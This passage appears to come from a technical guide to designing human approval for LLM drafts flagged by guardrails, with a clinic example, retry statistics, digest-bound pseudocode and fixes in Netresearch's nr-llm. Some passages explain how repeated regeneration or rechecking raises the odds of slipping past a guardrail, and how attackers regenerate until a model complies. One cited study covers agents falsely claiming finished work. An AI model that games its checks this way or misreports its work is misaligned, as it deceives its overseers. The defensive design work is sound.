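How much else gets through depends on who counts as the actor. If the actor is the clinic's whole reply system and the receptionist chooses seven days just to send one phone number, the 9 disclosures that the strict classifier caught in the invented week also go out. If the actor is a single patient's account, far fewer texts are exempt from the rule, but that patient could still receive somebody else's details during the week.

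Akto's design suits other decisions better. Its documentation gives the example of a policy that blocks access to a particular host (a server or domain). If an approver decides that the server is safe, that decision will probably still be right tomorrow, and asking again at every connection would waste time. But approving one draft reply doesn't establish that the next is safe, because it will contain different words. Akto shows approvers which actor they are exempting and which policy the actor will bypass, so a careful approver can see the scope of the decision, but the documentation doesn't show a way to choose a narrower one.

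Leaving the request undecided is safe but untidy. The policy stays in force, and each new attempt by the same actor creates another request.

### The odds on a second attempt

When the receptionist presses "regenerate", or a guardrail returns a retry verdict, the model writes a new draft. Whether the new draft is likely to pass depends on why the last one failed.

Generating the text again often fails because some prompts are much more likely than others to lead to a blocked draft. A patient who asks about opening hours will almost never get a reply that triggers the privacy rule, while a patient who asks for a phone number usually will. Suppose a guardrail blocks 5% of a model's drafts overall. If every prompt had the same 5% chance of a block, the guardrail would block only 5% of retries. It blocks more than that because retries come disproportionately from prompts that are likely to be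 blocked again.

A beta distribution can describe how the chance of a block varies from prompt to prompt. With parameters 0.1 and 1.9, the average chance of a block is 0.1 ÷ (0.1 + 1.9), which is still 5%. About 69% of prompts then have less than a 1% chance of a block, and about 2% have more than a 50% chance. After *n* blocks in a row on the same prompt, the chance that the guardrail also blocks the next draft is (0.1 + *n*) ÷ (2 + *n*).

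| Blocks so far on this prompt | Chance of another block if all prompts are alike | If prompts vary as above | If the task requires the forbidden text |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 5% | 100% |
| One | 5% | 36.7% | 100% |
| Two | 5% | 52.5% | 100% |
| Three | 5% | 62% | 100% |

Each block is evidence that the prompt tends to produce blocked drafts, so the chance that the next draft is blocked rises even though the model and the guardrail stay the same. The prompts that remain after a block are mostly the troublesome ones. Out of 1,000 prompts, the guardrail blocks about 50 first drafts, whether all prompts are equally likely to be blocked or some are more likely than others. If all are equally likely, 2 or 3 of those 50 are still blocked after one retry, and almost certainly none after a second. If some are more likely than others, about 18 are still blocked after one retry and about 10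 after two.

The two parameters are invented, and a real service might have a milder or more extreme spread. An operator can check this by recording block rates separately for first attempts and retries. If retries fail much more often than first attempts, most blocks come from the prompts rather than from chance.

The clinic's draft belongs in the last column because the patient asked for a phone number and the rule forbids phone numbers, so the rule will block every reply that answers her question. A retry can pass only if it leaves the number out, and then she has to write again. An automatic retry is worse than a plain block here because the software would record the exchange as a success.

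### How much refusals and verdicts vary

Experiments that repeat the same request many times suggest that the chances are very uneven. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, gave 876 harmful requests to four fairly small open models. Each model answered each request 20 times, using five random seeds at each of four temperatures (settings that control how randomly a model chooses words). Another model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, labelled every response as a refusal, partial help or compliance. Depending on the model, all 20 responses received the same label for 72% to 82% of the requests, though their wording could differ. The responses to the other requests received more than one label.

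Retrying would often change the outcome for requests about copyrighted material but hardly ever for requests about self-harm. Larsen called a request unstable if fewer than 16 of its 20 responses had the same label. Of the 112 copyright requests, 89% were unstable, compared with none of the 15 self-harm requests. Larsen suggests that safety training gives models clear guidance on self-harm but leaves them uncertain about copyright.

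At a temperature of zero, where a model always picks the most likely next word, 5% to 12% of requests changed labels across the five seeds, compared with 13% to 24% at a temperature of one. Retries will therefore probably help less when an operator lowers the temperature to get consistent replies.

Larsen measured the models' own refusals, and a separate guardrail may vary more or less than they do. In *RefusalBench*, Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) wrote 15 requests for dangerous biological work that any well-behaved model should refuse, and sent each one five times to 19 models. Seven models refused all 75 times. Four of them were Anthropic's, and their refusals came back as content filtering by the provider's infrastructure, outside the model. Retrying a request like these against such a filter is almost certainly pointless. However, a filter should block these requests, so the result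 doesn't show how often a retry would clear a false positive.

A language-model judge can change its verdict even when the text stays the same, so the clinic that sends an approved draft back through the same check may get a different result. The closest measurement to this situation comes from *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), a study of AI agents that left some of their assigned files unread. A judge, Claude Opus 4.8, decided whether each agent had admitted this, omitted it or falsely claimed to have finished. The researchers ran the judge eight times on identical input in each of 774 cases. It gave the same verdict all eight times in 91.1% of cases, and a single verdict matched the majority 97.7% of the time.

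Larsen found that when a model produced exactly the same response twice, the judge gave the two copies different labels in 0.44% of pairs for one model and 3.61% for another.

Repeated checks of the same answer produce different verdicts mainly in borderline cases. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) tested a system that estimates the probability that an answer meets a given criterion. When the system judged one set of answers five times, about 3% of the verdicts changed at least once, all on answers whose average probability was between 0.4 and 0.6. A language-model judge in the same study was less consistent, giving the same verdict again on 71 of 82 items in a spot check.

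Judges vary more when they have to choose the better of two responses, which is harder than checking one text against a rule. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (Ayyagari, 2026) ran four judges ten times each at a temperature of zero. About 5% of verdicts from the main judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, flipped between runs. The rate was about 40% on the items where its verdict changed at all, which implies that roughly one item in eight accounted for all the flips. Across the four judges, flip rates ranged from 0.13% to 9.7%, so the choice of judge can matter more than any setting.

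Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, found the same pattern when two older OpenAI models judged 29 questions with 50 repeats. On average, 13.6% of verdicts differed from the majority verdict for their question. The median was 4% for one judge and 6% for the other, and a minority of questions with rates above 20% pulled up the average. Yagubyan left the temperature at its default of one and chose pairs of responses that were close in quality, which makes this a stress test. In *Rating Roulette* (2025), the most consistent judge gave the same verdict in all three runs for only 61.3% of cases in a set of open-ended conversations.

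For the clinic, these results mean that a second pass through a judge would usually lead to another block but occasionally let the output through. The receptionist's approvals would seem to work on some days and fail on others, and a developer who tested the approve button once might see it succeed by luck.

### When a retry is worth making

Retries work well against random faults, such as a dropped connection, a response that arrives cut off, or a missing bracket that stops the software from reading the result. These faults don't make the next attempt more likely to fail, and a program can check the result exactly. Retries also work well for simple requirements of form. In one of Pydantic's examples, an output check looks for a source citation and, if there is none, sends the answer back to the model with an instruction to include one. This is better than a blind retry because the model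 receives the reason for the failure and can fix the problem without making the answer worse.

*Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (2026) gives the strongest form of the theoretical case for retrying. If the checker never makes a mistake, attempts are independent, and retries are unlimited, the software is practically certain to end with a correct result. The expected cost per step, measured in model calls, is (1 + *c*) ÷ (1 − *ε*), where *c* is the cost of a check and *ε* is the chance that an attempt fails. If one attempt in five fails and a check costs a tenth as much as a model call, a correct result costs an average of 1.1 ÷ 0.8, or about 1.4 calls.

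The proof requires *ε* to be less than one, but for the clinic's phone number it equals one, so a program with unlimited retries would never stop. The proof also requires a perfect checker, and guardrails make mistakes.

An imperfect check flags some correct answers, and a retry can spoil them. According to *Detection Is Not Enough* (2026), a retry does more good than harm only if *πR* is greater than (1 − *π*)*D*. Here *π* is the share of flagged answers that are really wrong, *R* is the share of those that a retry repairs, and *D* is the share of flagged but correct answers that a retry spoils.

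In the study's test on 1,319 questions, replacing every flagged answer with a second attempt gained only 8 correct answers. Using further evidence to choose between the two attempts gained 15 and raised accuracy from 27.8% to 29.0%, a difference small enough to be due to chance. On a smaller development set, retrying the flagged questions raised accuracy by 4.8 percentage points, whereas retrying the same number of randomly chosen questions lowered it by 2.7. So the flags carried information about which questions to retry, but that didn't guarantee that retrying them would help.

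False positives make this worse. In the clinic's invented week, the strict classifier flags 59 drafts, of which 9 are disclosures. Suppose retries repaired 80% of those 9, or about 7. If a disclosure counts as no worse than a spoiled reply, the retries would be worthwhile only if they spoiled fewer than about 7 of the 50 harmless drafts. A clinic might weigh disclosures much more heavily and so accept more spoiled replies. But when the harmless drafts contain details that the patients asked for, a retry that passes will have removed those details, so nearly every false positive that passes on a retry becomes a worse reply.

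A retry must also produce new text, which doesn't always happen. Before Netresearch moved nr-llm's guardrail inside the layers that store responses, a retry could return the stored response instead of calling the provider, and the guardrail would have checked the same text again.

### What repeated attempts select for

Each new draft also gives the guardrail another chance to miss something. Suppose a prompt leads the model to disclose another patient's details every time, and the guardrail catches 90% of such texts. If its misses are independent, the chance that it catches all of the first five drafts is 0.9⁵, or 59%. Software that retries until a draft passes therefore has a 41% chance of sending the patient's details within five attempts, and a 65% chance within ten.

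Netresearch allows one retry in nr-llm, so the guardrail checks at most two drafts and the chance of a miss in this example is 19%, still almost double the 10% for a single attempt. Real misses are unlikely to be fully independent, because drafts from the same prompt resemble one another. If the guardrail catches one disclosure, it will probably catch the next, and the true figures would then be lower. But adding attempts can't lower the risk, and it favours texts that the guardrail wrongly passes.

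*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) reports this effect in code. The researchers had models write programs repeatedly until one passed a set of tests, then looked for bugs the tests had missed. The more attempts a program had needed, the more likely it was to contain such a bug, even though every attempt was made in the same way. This happens because models solve easy tasks within the first few attempts. The tasks that remain are hard, and there a program that passes the tests is more often wrong in a way they missed than correct. The models in those experiments are old now, but the argument doesn't depend on how good the model is. It requires only that tasks differ in difficulty and that the check can be wrong.

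Better guardrails would reduce the problem without removing it. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) proves that, if a model can produce any string of characters, a perfect guardrail exists only for rules that some program can always check correctly, such as "no sequence of eleven digits". For rules about what a text means or what effect it has, every guardrail, including one that is itself a language model, misclassifies infinitely many texts. The proof doesn't show how common those texts are in practice, and they could be very rare, but enough retries could still find one.

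Attackers can also regenerate a response until a model complies with a harmful request. Larsen examined cases where a model complied at least once in 20 responses. In half of them, the expected number of attempts before the first compliance was two or fewer. An application that automatically retries after each block makes those attempts for the attacker.

Repeating the check on one unchanged text causes a similar distortion. If a judge flags a borderline draft 60% of the time, the draft has a 78% chance of passing at least one of three checks. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns about this in software testing, where teams often rerun a test that fails erratically. If they rerun it until it passes and don't record the attempts, the accepted work will contain too many items that passed by chance. It proposes giving every run its own record, tied to the exact version of the work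 it judged. Reviewers can then distinguish a text that passed on the fourth try from one that passed on the first.

Limits on retries also need to cover the whole application. nr-llm returns an error to the calling program when a text is denied, and programmers commonly make their software repeat any call that ends in an error. If the clinic's application makes three such calls and nr-llm allows two drafts in each, the guardrail may check six drafts, and the chance of a miss in the example rises from 19% to 47%. The operator can prevent this by handling a guardrail denial differently from a lost connection and counting every attempt at the same reply toward a single limit.

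## How can a system release exactly what was approved?

Most of these failures come from software that stores the receptionist's "yes" but not the draft she approved. A working system stores the draft and links her decision to it, so it can deliver the draft without calling the model again.

### The procedure

The tie is a digest, a short fingerprint computed from a text, which changes if the text changes. A standard method called SHA-256 turns a text of any length into a fingerprint of 64 characters, and changing one digit of a phone number produces a completely different one. The procedure has nine steps:

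1. The model writes the draft once.
2. The guardrail screens the draft and flags it.
3. The software stores the draft exactly as the model wrote it, with the guardrail's verdict, the destination, a deadline, and a digest of the text and destination.
4. The reviewer's page displays the stored draft and its destination, and keeps the digest in a hidden field.
5. The reviewer decides, and her decision goes back to the server with the digest of what she saw.
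6. The software claims the item, which means changing its state from "held" to "claimed" in a way that only one decision can.
7. It reads the item again, computes the digest afresh and compares it with the one in the decision.
8. It writes an audit entry with the reviewer's name, the decision, the digest and the time. If it can't record an approval, it doesn't send the text.
9. It sends the stored text once and records that it has done so.

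In pseudocode, steps 6 to 9 look like this:

```
decide(item_id, answer, seen_digest, reviewer):
    if not claim(item_id):
        return "Someone has already decided, or the draft has expired."
    item = load(item_id)
    if digest(item) != seen_digest:
        return_to_held(item)
        return "The draft has changed. Please read it again."
    if answer == "reject":
        write_audit(item, reviewer, "reject", seen_digest)
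        set_state(item, "rejected")
        return "Rejected."
    if not still_current(item):
        return_to_held(item)
        return "The facts behind this draft have changed."
    if not write_audit(item, reviewer, "approve", seen_digest):
        return_to_held(item)
        return "The system can't record approvals at the moment."
    send(item.text, item.destination, key=item_id)
    write_audit(item, "system", "sent", seen_digest)
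    set_state(item, "released")
    return "Sent."
```

The system claims an item with a single database instruction that sets its state to "claimed" if the state is "held" and the deadline has not passed. If two decisions arrive together, the database applies one of them, and the other has no effect because the item is no longer held.

| State | Meaning | What can follow |
|---|---|---|
| Held | The draft is waiting for a decision | Claimed, or expired at the deadline |
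| Claimed | The software is acting on one decision | Released, rejected, or held again if a check fails |
| Released | The software has sent the text | Nothing |
| Rejected | The reviewer has refused the text | Staff answer the patient another way |
| Expired | The deadline passed without a decision | Staff answer the patient another way |

At the clinic, the patient asks for the physiotherapy desk's number at 10:02. The privacy rule flags the model's draft, and the software stores it with her email address, a 2 pm deadline and a digest that begins 7c1e. Two receptionists open the inbox and see the same draft. One approves it at 10:20, and her decision includes the digest. The software claims the item, computes the digest of the stored draft again and finds that it matches. It then writes the audit entry and sends the email. When the other receptionist presses "approve" a minute later, his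 claim fails, and the page shows that someone has already decided. The patient gets one email, with the text that both receptionists read.

### An approval that landed on the wrong request

Approvals can go wrong when a system lacks some of these steps or runs them in the wrong order. Netresearch's *ADR-132* (2026), dated 9 August, describes two such faults in the code that handles approval of tool calls in its nr-llm extension. An administrator could approve one request and have the approval apply to another, and a tool could have made a change with no record of who had allowed it.

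nr-llm asks for approval one turn at a time, a turn being all the tool calls that the model proposes in one response. A run can pause on one turn, continue, and pause again on the next, and it keeps the same ID throughout. An approval that names only the run is therefore ambiguous. Suppose an administrator leaves a page open and a colleague refuses the request on it. The model continues and proposes something else, and the administrator's old page can now approve a request that it never displayed.

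Netresearch had anticipated this in July and put a SHA-256 digest of the pending calls in a hidden field on the inbox page. But the playground, which could also approve runs, had no such check. The inbox made its check too early, before the claim. With two administrators, Anna and Ben, the fault could unfold like this:

1. Anna and Ben both have turn 1 on their screens. Anna presses "approve", and the software finds that her digest matches.
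2. Before her request can claim the run, Ben's approval of turn 1 claims it. The tools run, the model continues, and the run pauses on turn 2.
3. Anna's request now claims the run, which is waiting again, and the software executes turn 2.

Anna's digest was correct when the software checked it but out of date a moment later. Netresearch had known about this gap and accepted it because it was narrow. In August it closed the gap by passing the digest with the decision to the code that claims the run. After the claim, that code reloads the run and compares digests, so no other request can change the run between the check and the execution. It treats a missing digest like a wrong one, which also closed the hole in the playground.

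When the digests differ, nr-llm returns the run to the inbox for the administrator to review the current request. If it can't return the run, it ends the run, because neither the inbox nor the clean-up program would detect a run marked as "running" with nothing working on it. Before claiming a run, the software also checks that it can read the saved data. If it discovered damage only after the claim, it would have to end the run and erase the evidence. The clinic has the same reason to check that it can decrypt a draft before claiming it.

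A clinic that gave every draft its own number and never altered a stored draft could do without the digest, since the number would identify the text. The digest would still protect against mistakes, such as a later version of the software overwriting a draft under its old number. The system must compute the digest from the stored text each time it checks, because a digest saved beside the text would still match after someone changed only the text. If the patient still has the email, the digest also lets the clinic prove which words the receptionist approved, even after deleting the draft.

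Netresearch includes only the pending calls in the digest, because the conversation and the usage counters change every round and would make every digest stale. For an email, the clinic should include the text, subject, address and any attachments, but not the time the draft has been waiting. Netresearch also moved the digest calculation into one shared piece of code, because separate versions could end up comparing different things. Web forms can change the line breaks in a text when they submit it, so the page should send back the digest it received rather than a copy of the text for the server to process.

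Other approval software ties a decision less closely to the approved content. pkg.go.dev's *approval* (2026) documents a package for the Go programming language in which an approver signs each authorisation with a private key. The signature covers details including the action, the run, the period of validity and a single-use number, so nobody can reuse the approval in another run. But it identifies the action only by name, so a signed approval to "send email" would fit any email in that run unless the developer fills in the optional Detail field. Putting a digest of the text in that field would solve the problem. By default, the package also keeps its list of used numbers in memory and loses it when the program restarts, so an operator needs permanent storage to enforce single use across restarts.

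### Recording the approval before sending

nr-llm's other fault was in its record-keeping. The function that recorded approvals caught every error, logged a warning and let the run continue. If the database failed at the wrong moment, a destructive tool call could go ahead with nothing to show who had approved it. Since August the function has reported whether it succeeded. If it fails and the turn includes a tool that changes something, the tool doesn't run and the request returns to the inbox.

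Most software carries on when it fails to write a log entry, and Netresearch's *ADR-036* (2026) explains why that is wrong for an audit trail. The company's key-management software links its log entries in a chain of hashes, which reveals altered entries, and a further control reveals deleted ones. Neither can reveal an entry that the software never wrote, because the remaining entries still form an unbroken chain. The only protection is to prevent an action from taking effect unless its log entry is written.

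Netresearch applies this condition only where it prevents harm. A tool that only reads data continues even if the software can't record the approval. A refusal also takes effect without a record, because otherwise the dangerous request would stay open for someone else to approve. The clinic's pseudocode also lets rejections take effect without a record.

The drawback is that the clinic can't release any flagged drafts while its audit store is down. This is minor, since only 59 drafts a week are flagged and the other 941 replies go out as usual. A more likely problem is that nobody has connected the audit trail. The Go package sends every decision to a log before returning the result, but its default log discards everything.

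### Sending once

An audit entry written before delivery proves that someone approved the email but not that it was sent, so the software writes another entry after sending. If the clinic's server crashes partway through, these entries help show what happened. A claimed draft with no approval entry was not sent, and the software can return it to the inbox. A draft with an approval entry but no "sent" entry may or may not have reached the patient.

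Automatic retries make this worse, as Netresearch's *ADR-111* (2026) explains. In nr-llm's queue, a worker (a program that carries out jobs) holds each job on a lease, which it renews only after finishing an operation. If a tool call takes longer than the lease, the queue treats the worker as failed and gives the job to another one, so the tool acts twice. A repeated website search is harmless, but a tool that sent email would send the message twice.

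Netresearch's *ADR-112* prevents duplicate writes by recording each write before it starts and refusing to retry a run that stopped while the record was open. The write then happens at most once but may not happen at all, so someone has to check whether it did. The protection has to cover the part of the run after approval because, as *ADR-141* points out, that is when the approved write executes.

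Another solution is to make retries harmless. In *Reliable document approvals with human-in-the-loop workflows*, a guide on Temporal's website, Phillip recommends attaching an idempotency key to every outgoing request. The key stays the same on each attempt, so the receiving service can recognise and ignore repeats. The pseudocode uses the item's number as the key. This works only if the clinic's email service supports such keys. If it doesn't, the clinic has to risk either sending a message twice or not sending it at all. Sending twice is clearly better for a reply with a phone number, but it would be much worse for a message that instructs a bank to pay someone.

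The clean-up program that looks for stuck claims can also cause a double delivery if it treats a slow server as failed and returns the draft to the inbox when that server is about to send it. In Netresearch's system, the database instruction that takes a job away also rechecks that the lease has expired. Likewise, the instruction that writes the clinic's approval entry should confirm that the server's claim still stands.

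### What changes for a finished text

nr-llm's safeguards apply to tool calls. As of the August records, Netresearch had not built the equivalent for a finished answer. Most of the design carries over, and some of it gets simpler.

Netresearch saves the whole conversation with a pending tool call because the model continues after the approver decides, even if the approver refuses. A finished text is either delivered or withheld after review, with no further work by the model, so the clinic has to save only the draft and whatever the reviewer needs to judge it.

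A digest of an email tool call covers the destination because the call's arguments include the address. When the output is only text, the application may decide separately where to send it, so the digest needs to include the address as well. Otherwise, a correctly approved reply to one patient could be sent to another.

The exception for read-only tools does not apply here, because every release sends something to someone. The clinic should therefore never release a flagged text without an audit entry.

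The release step also has to get past the rule that flagged the draft. The simplest way is to send the stored text by a route that doesn't apply that rule. If the clinic's mail gateway applies the same rule again, it must look up the digest and find a recorded approval for that rule. Approval of the phone number should not exempt the draft from a different rule about medicines, and some rules may not allow approval at all.

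### Keeping the model's first answer

Developers rarely have to build all of this themselves, because several frameworks can preserve a model's output while a person decides whether to approve it. The frameworks differ in what they store and how much the developer has to add.

When a paused node in LangGraph resumes, it restarts from the beginning. The developer can put drafting, screening, pausing and sending in separate nodes so that the restart repeats only the pause. LangChain recommends putting actions such as sending after the pause, in a separate node if possible. If the receptionist wants a new draft, the workflow can return to the drafting node and pause again, so her earlier answer doesn't apply to the new text.

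Recent versions of LangGraph also let the developer specify which fields an answer must contain. The clinic could require a digest along with the "yes". LangGraph would then reject an answer without a digest, but the clinic's code would still have to compare the digest with the draft.

OpenAI's Agents SDK resumes a run from its saved state, which the application can store as text in a database, according to OpenAI's *Human-in-the-loop*. The stored tool call keeps its original arguments. A program can load the same saved state twice, so the clinic should make its own claim on the run before resuming it. The clinic should also store its code's version number with each saved run. OpenAI recommends this for approvals that take a long time, because a new version may not handle a run that an old version saved.

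The SDK's "alwaysApprove" option defeats the purpose of approving individual texts, because it approves every further use of the same tool for the rest of the run. If the tool sends email, the receptionist would be approving messages that the model hasn't written yet. The setting still applies after the application saves and reloads the run.

After a crash, Temporal reruns a workflow's code from the start but takes the results of completed steps from a stored history. Temporal's *AI reference architecture* therefore tells developers to put every model call in an Activity, Temporal's name for a step whose result is saved in that history. When the code reruns, the workflow gets the original draft back. A model call placed directly in the workflow's code would run again and return a different draft. Temporal's *AI Engineering Patterns* adds that a recorded step returns the same result even if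 the prompt has since changed.

An Activity can still run twice if the machine crashes after the work is done but before Temporal records the result. Repeating the drafting step is harmless because no one has seen the lost draft, but repeating the sending step would send the email twice, so that step needs an idempotency key.

In Temporal's tutorial *Human in the loop*, a person can send a "keep" signal, which continues with the stored output, or edit the prompt, which generates a new one. A clinic's "approve" button should always continue with the stored output.

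Durable storage doesn't guarantee that a decision applies to the right text. In Temporal's *Human-in-the-loop AI agent*, each approval request has an ID, and the workflow ignores decisions that name a different request. Decisions in Phillip's guide include the approver's address, the outcome, a comment and a time, but not the version of the document. If the submitter replaces the document after a reviewer asks for changes, an approval from a page that still shows the old version would count for the new one. The workflow also stores only a link to the document, so someone could change the file behind the link while the workflow waits. This is the same fault that Netresearch fixed in August, and a team that builds on the guide should add a digest of the document's contents.

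### Turning the text into a tool call

If an operator's software supports approval only for actions, the operator can make sending the text an action. The clinic defines a tool called send_reply, with fields for the address, subject and body. The model puts its draft in the body, and the receptionist approves or rejects the whole call. LangChain and OpenAI both use an email tool as an example in their guides. In nr-llm, the existing digest, claim and audit checks would then cover the text.

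If the tool always requires approval, the receptionist has to read every reply, which at the clinic would mean 1,000 approvals a week instead of 59. By 2 December 2026, Netresearch listed 23 tools in nr-llm that change a website, and every call to them pauses for approval. OpenAI's SDK lets the developer supply a function that decides whether each call needs approval. In OpenAI's example, an email pauses only if its subject contains the word "spam". The clinic could put its privacy rule in that function so that only flagged replies wait.

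The rule needs to run at the tool, because the SDK's output guardrails check only the last agent's final text, after the email has been sent. OpenAI advises developers to put such checks next to the tool that takes the action.

The model can also answer in plain text without using the tool, so the draft never reaches the approval step. To prevent harm, the clinic can make the tool the only way to reach the patient and alert staff if a run ends without a call to it. The clinic should also discard the closing message that the model usually writes after the tool runs, such as "I have sent the reply". After a rejection, the model may draft another reply and request the tool again, so the clinic should end the run at the rejection unless the receptionist has asked for a new draft.

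nr-llm accepts one decision for a whole turn. If the model proposes emails to two patients in the same turn, a single "yes" sends both. A limit of one reply per run avoids the problem.

### When an approval goes out of date

A draft can become wrong while it waits, even if its text doesn't change. Suppose the clinic gives the physiotherapy desk a new phone number at 10:10. The digest still matches at 10:20, so the patient receives exactly the text the receptionist approved, with a number that no longer works.

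Netresearch changed its mind about a similar problem. In ADR-136, it had decided that a change to the target should not block an approved action. Its tools at the time set fixed values, such as a new description for a web page. If a colleague edited the old description in the meantime, the approver's knowledge of it was out of date, but the tool still wrote the approved text.

Ten days later a tool arrived that adds an image to a list. Its preview showed the list growing from two images to three, with the new one last. If someone else added an image first, the same approval would produce a list of four. Netresearch's *ADR-184* (2026), dated 31 August, therefore reversed the decision. Just before an approved turn executes, nr-llm now regenerates the previews and compares them with the ones the approver saw. If any have changed, none of the calls run, and the approver gets a new request with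 the current previews.

Netresearch had earlier objected that such a check would leave a run stuck, because the approver couldn't edit the request and the model wasn't running to create a new one. Asking for approval again avoids this, though if the page is edited often, the approver may be asked more than once.

A reply to a patient can become false while it waits for approval, so the clinic needs to check its facts as well as the digest. The reasoning in ADR-136 would not require the fact check, because the reply, like the page description, goes out with the same words whatever happens in the meantime. Netresearch also keeps its two checks separate, because one confirms which request the approver saw and the other confirms whether the request's target has changed.

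Software can't easily tell whether a finished text is still true, but it can store the facts that the draft relied on and compare them with the current values at release. For the clinic, these might be the desk's number in the staff directory, the patient's address on file and the time of her last message. In the pseudocode, still_current makes this comparison. It should check the desk's number, not the directory's last-edited date, because otherwise unrelated edits would cancel approvals. Netresearch ignores such dates too. If the directory is unavailable, the draft should stay held, as nr-llm refuses an approval when it can't regenerate a preview that the approver saw.

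When a fact has changed, the software stores the new value and the reviewer's page displays it with the draft. The digest should include these stored facts, so that a colleague whose page still shows the old value can't approve the draft. Judging by its design records, nr-llm may not prevent this, because its digest covers the tool calls but not the previews. Any notice that explains the change should stay out of the comparison. Netresearch realised that if it added the notice to the preview, every later check would find a mismatch and send the request back.

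Several kinds of change should cancel an approval, or stop one from taking effect:

| What happens before delivery | What the software should do |
|---|---|
| The text, subject, address or an attachment changes | Show the new version and ask again |
| A stored fact changes | Show the change and ask again |
| The patient writes again, or staff answer her by phone | Ask whether the reply is still useful |
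| A new rule forbids the text | Hold or block it under the new rule |
| The reviewer withdraws the approval or loses the right to approve | Return the draft to the inbox |
| The deadline passes | Mark the draft as expired |

The clinic's software sends a reply within seconds of approval, so most of the waiting usually happens before the decision. If the clinic holds approved replies until the next morning, it should repeat the checks just before sending them.

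The deadline guards against changes that the software cannot detect. Published examples vary widely. LangGraph waits indefinitely, Temporal's sample agent stops waiting after five minutes, and an example in *Human in the loop*, a guide from the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, allows seven days. Phillip's workflow gives the approver 24 hours by default. If the operator has named a backup approver, that person then gets the same amount of time. The workflow rejects the document if nobody responds. It can also send reminders, but the default interval is also 24 hours, so the first reminder is due just as the approver's time runs out.

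These figures are settings in sample code, and the clinic should set its own based on how long the reply stays useful. A draft about a Thursday appointment should expire well before Thursday. Expiry should never release the text. OpenAI likewise advises treating an approval review that times out in cybersecurity work as a refusal. At the deadline, the clinic's software can change the state from "held" to "expired" with the same kind of conditional instruction it uses to record a decision, so that a last-second approval and the expiry can't both take effect. It should then tell the staff that the patient is still waiting for an answer.

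## What if the reviewer corrects the text?

Suppose the model's draft reply is fine except that it gives the physiotherapy desk's old number. The receptionist wants to fix the number and send the reply. She can edit the draft herself or mask part of it without regenerating the text, or she can ask the model to rewrite it.

### Editing, masking and rewriting

In a direct edit, the receptionist types the current number over the old one, and everything else stays as the model wrote it. In a redaction, she selects a passage and the software replaces it with a gap or a tag. Redaction suits a draft that includes a second number the patient doesn't need. It adds no new facts, and a program can confirm this by checking that the result matches the original everywhere outside the masked passages. But the gap can still spoil a reply if the sentence around it no longer makes sense.

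If the receptionist gives an instruction such as "use the new number and leave the rest alone", the software calls the model again, and the model may also change the opening hours. The software therefore has to screen the rewrite, hold it and show it to her, as it would any new draft. If she only wants help with the wording, the page can put the model's suggestion in the edit box. Whatever she submits from the box is then a direct edit, which the software can send without another model call.

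LangChain documents a direct edit for LangGraph. A node pauses and shows the stored text, the application resumes it with the reviewer's version, and the node writes that version into the field that held the model's draft. Later nodes then use the edited text. This works well for sending the reply, but it overwrites the original in the workflow's current state. A developer can keep both versions by giving the edit its own field:

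```
def review_node(state):
    answer = interrupt({"draft": state["draft"]})
    return {"final_text": answer["text"],
            "edit_reason": answer["reason"]}
```

LangChain's email tool also lets the reviewer change the address, subject or body before it sends the message. In LangChain's example, the reviewer's answer is labelled "approve" but contains a new subject line. The message history keeps the model's proposed subject, and the tool's result names only the recipient. Someone who read that history later would conclude that the email went out with the model's subject.

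### How well people correct machine text

Research on post-editing, the correction of machine translations, gives the best measurements of what happens when a person corrects a machine's text. Minder, Mestivier and Kübler (2026), in *Machine Translation and Post-Editing*, had people correct French translations of English research abstracts about language technology. Sixteen of the editors were researchers in that field, who were encouraged to work on their own papers. The other four were a mix of translators, linguists, students and teachers. The study then graded 24 machine translations that both groups had edited, subtracting points from 100 for each error according to its severity.

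The average score rose from 61.7 for the machine's text to 87.2 after the researchers' edits and 77.9 after the translators'. The counts behind these scores show what the editors missed and what they broke:

| What the editor did | Researchers | Translators |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected a machine error | 255 | 194 |
| Changed a machine error, but left it wrong | 30 | 33 |
| Left a machine error alone | 68 | 131 |
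| Replaced correct text with other correct text | 99 | 49 |
| Replaced correct text with an error | 33 | 26 |

The researchers corrected 72% of the machine's errors and the translators 54%. Both groups added roughly one new error for every eight they corrected. When the researchers changed text that was already correct, they made it wrong in 33 of 132 cases (25%). The translators did so in 35% of cases.

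The study had only four translators, so the gap between the groups could partly reflect differences between individuals. All the most severe errors that remained after editing came from one translator's version of one text. Revising a whole abstract is also much harder than replacing a phone number, so a receptionist who changes one line would probably make fewer mistakes. Still, the study gives good reason not to assume that a corrected text is free of errors.

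Editing doesn't always improve a text much. *QE4PE* (2025), a study of professional post-editors, found that machine translations and their edited versions had similar distributions of quality ratings. This may be because the machine translations were already good.

### Should the guardrail check the corrected text?

The main argument for screening a corrected text again is that reviewers can miss errors or add new ones. The receptionist could paste the wrong line from a list of contacts, or fix the number and overlook another patient's name in the next sentence. The guardrail checked only the original text, so its earlier result doesn't cover the new version.

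The argument against running the guardrail again on the corrected text is that it may repeat its mistake. The corrected reply still contains a phone number, so the privacy rule flags it again. A trained classifier might do the same, because a small correction may barely change its score. Minder and colleagues scored all 337 of their edited texts with COMET, a model that rates translations. The average score rose by less than one point after editing, while human graders of the smaller set found gains of 16 and 26 points. The scales aren't directly comparable, but an automatic score can fail to reflect much of what a person has repaired.

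The clinic could choose among three policies. Under the first, the guardrail checks the corrected text in full and its decision is final. Under the second, it checks the text but can only warn the receptionist. Under the third, fixed rules can still stop the text, but the flag she has already reviewed no longer counts. The table applies each policy to three edits, assuming the clinic has a fixed rule against stating medicine doses in emails.

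| The receptionist's edit | Full check, verdict final | Check that only warns | Fixed rules bind, reviewed flag does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enters the desk's current number | Blocked | Sent after a warning | Sent |
| Pastes another patient's mobile number by mistake | Blocked | Sent if she dismisses the warning | Sent, unless the software treats the new number as a new finding |
| Adds "take two tablets beforehand" | Blocked | Sent if she dismisses the warning | Blocked by the medicine rule |

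The first policy makes the edit button useless for this false positive, because no reply with a number can pass. It also encourages staff to evade the rule, for example by spelling out the digits. The second policy never blocks a text, but the receptionist would see a warning every time she corrected a phone number and would probably start dismissing warnings without reading them.

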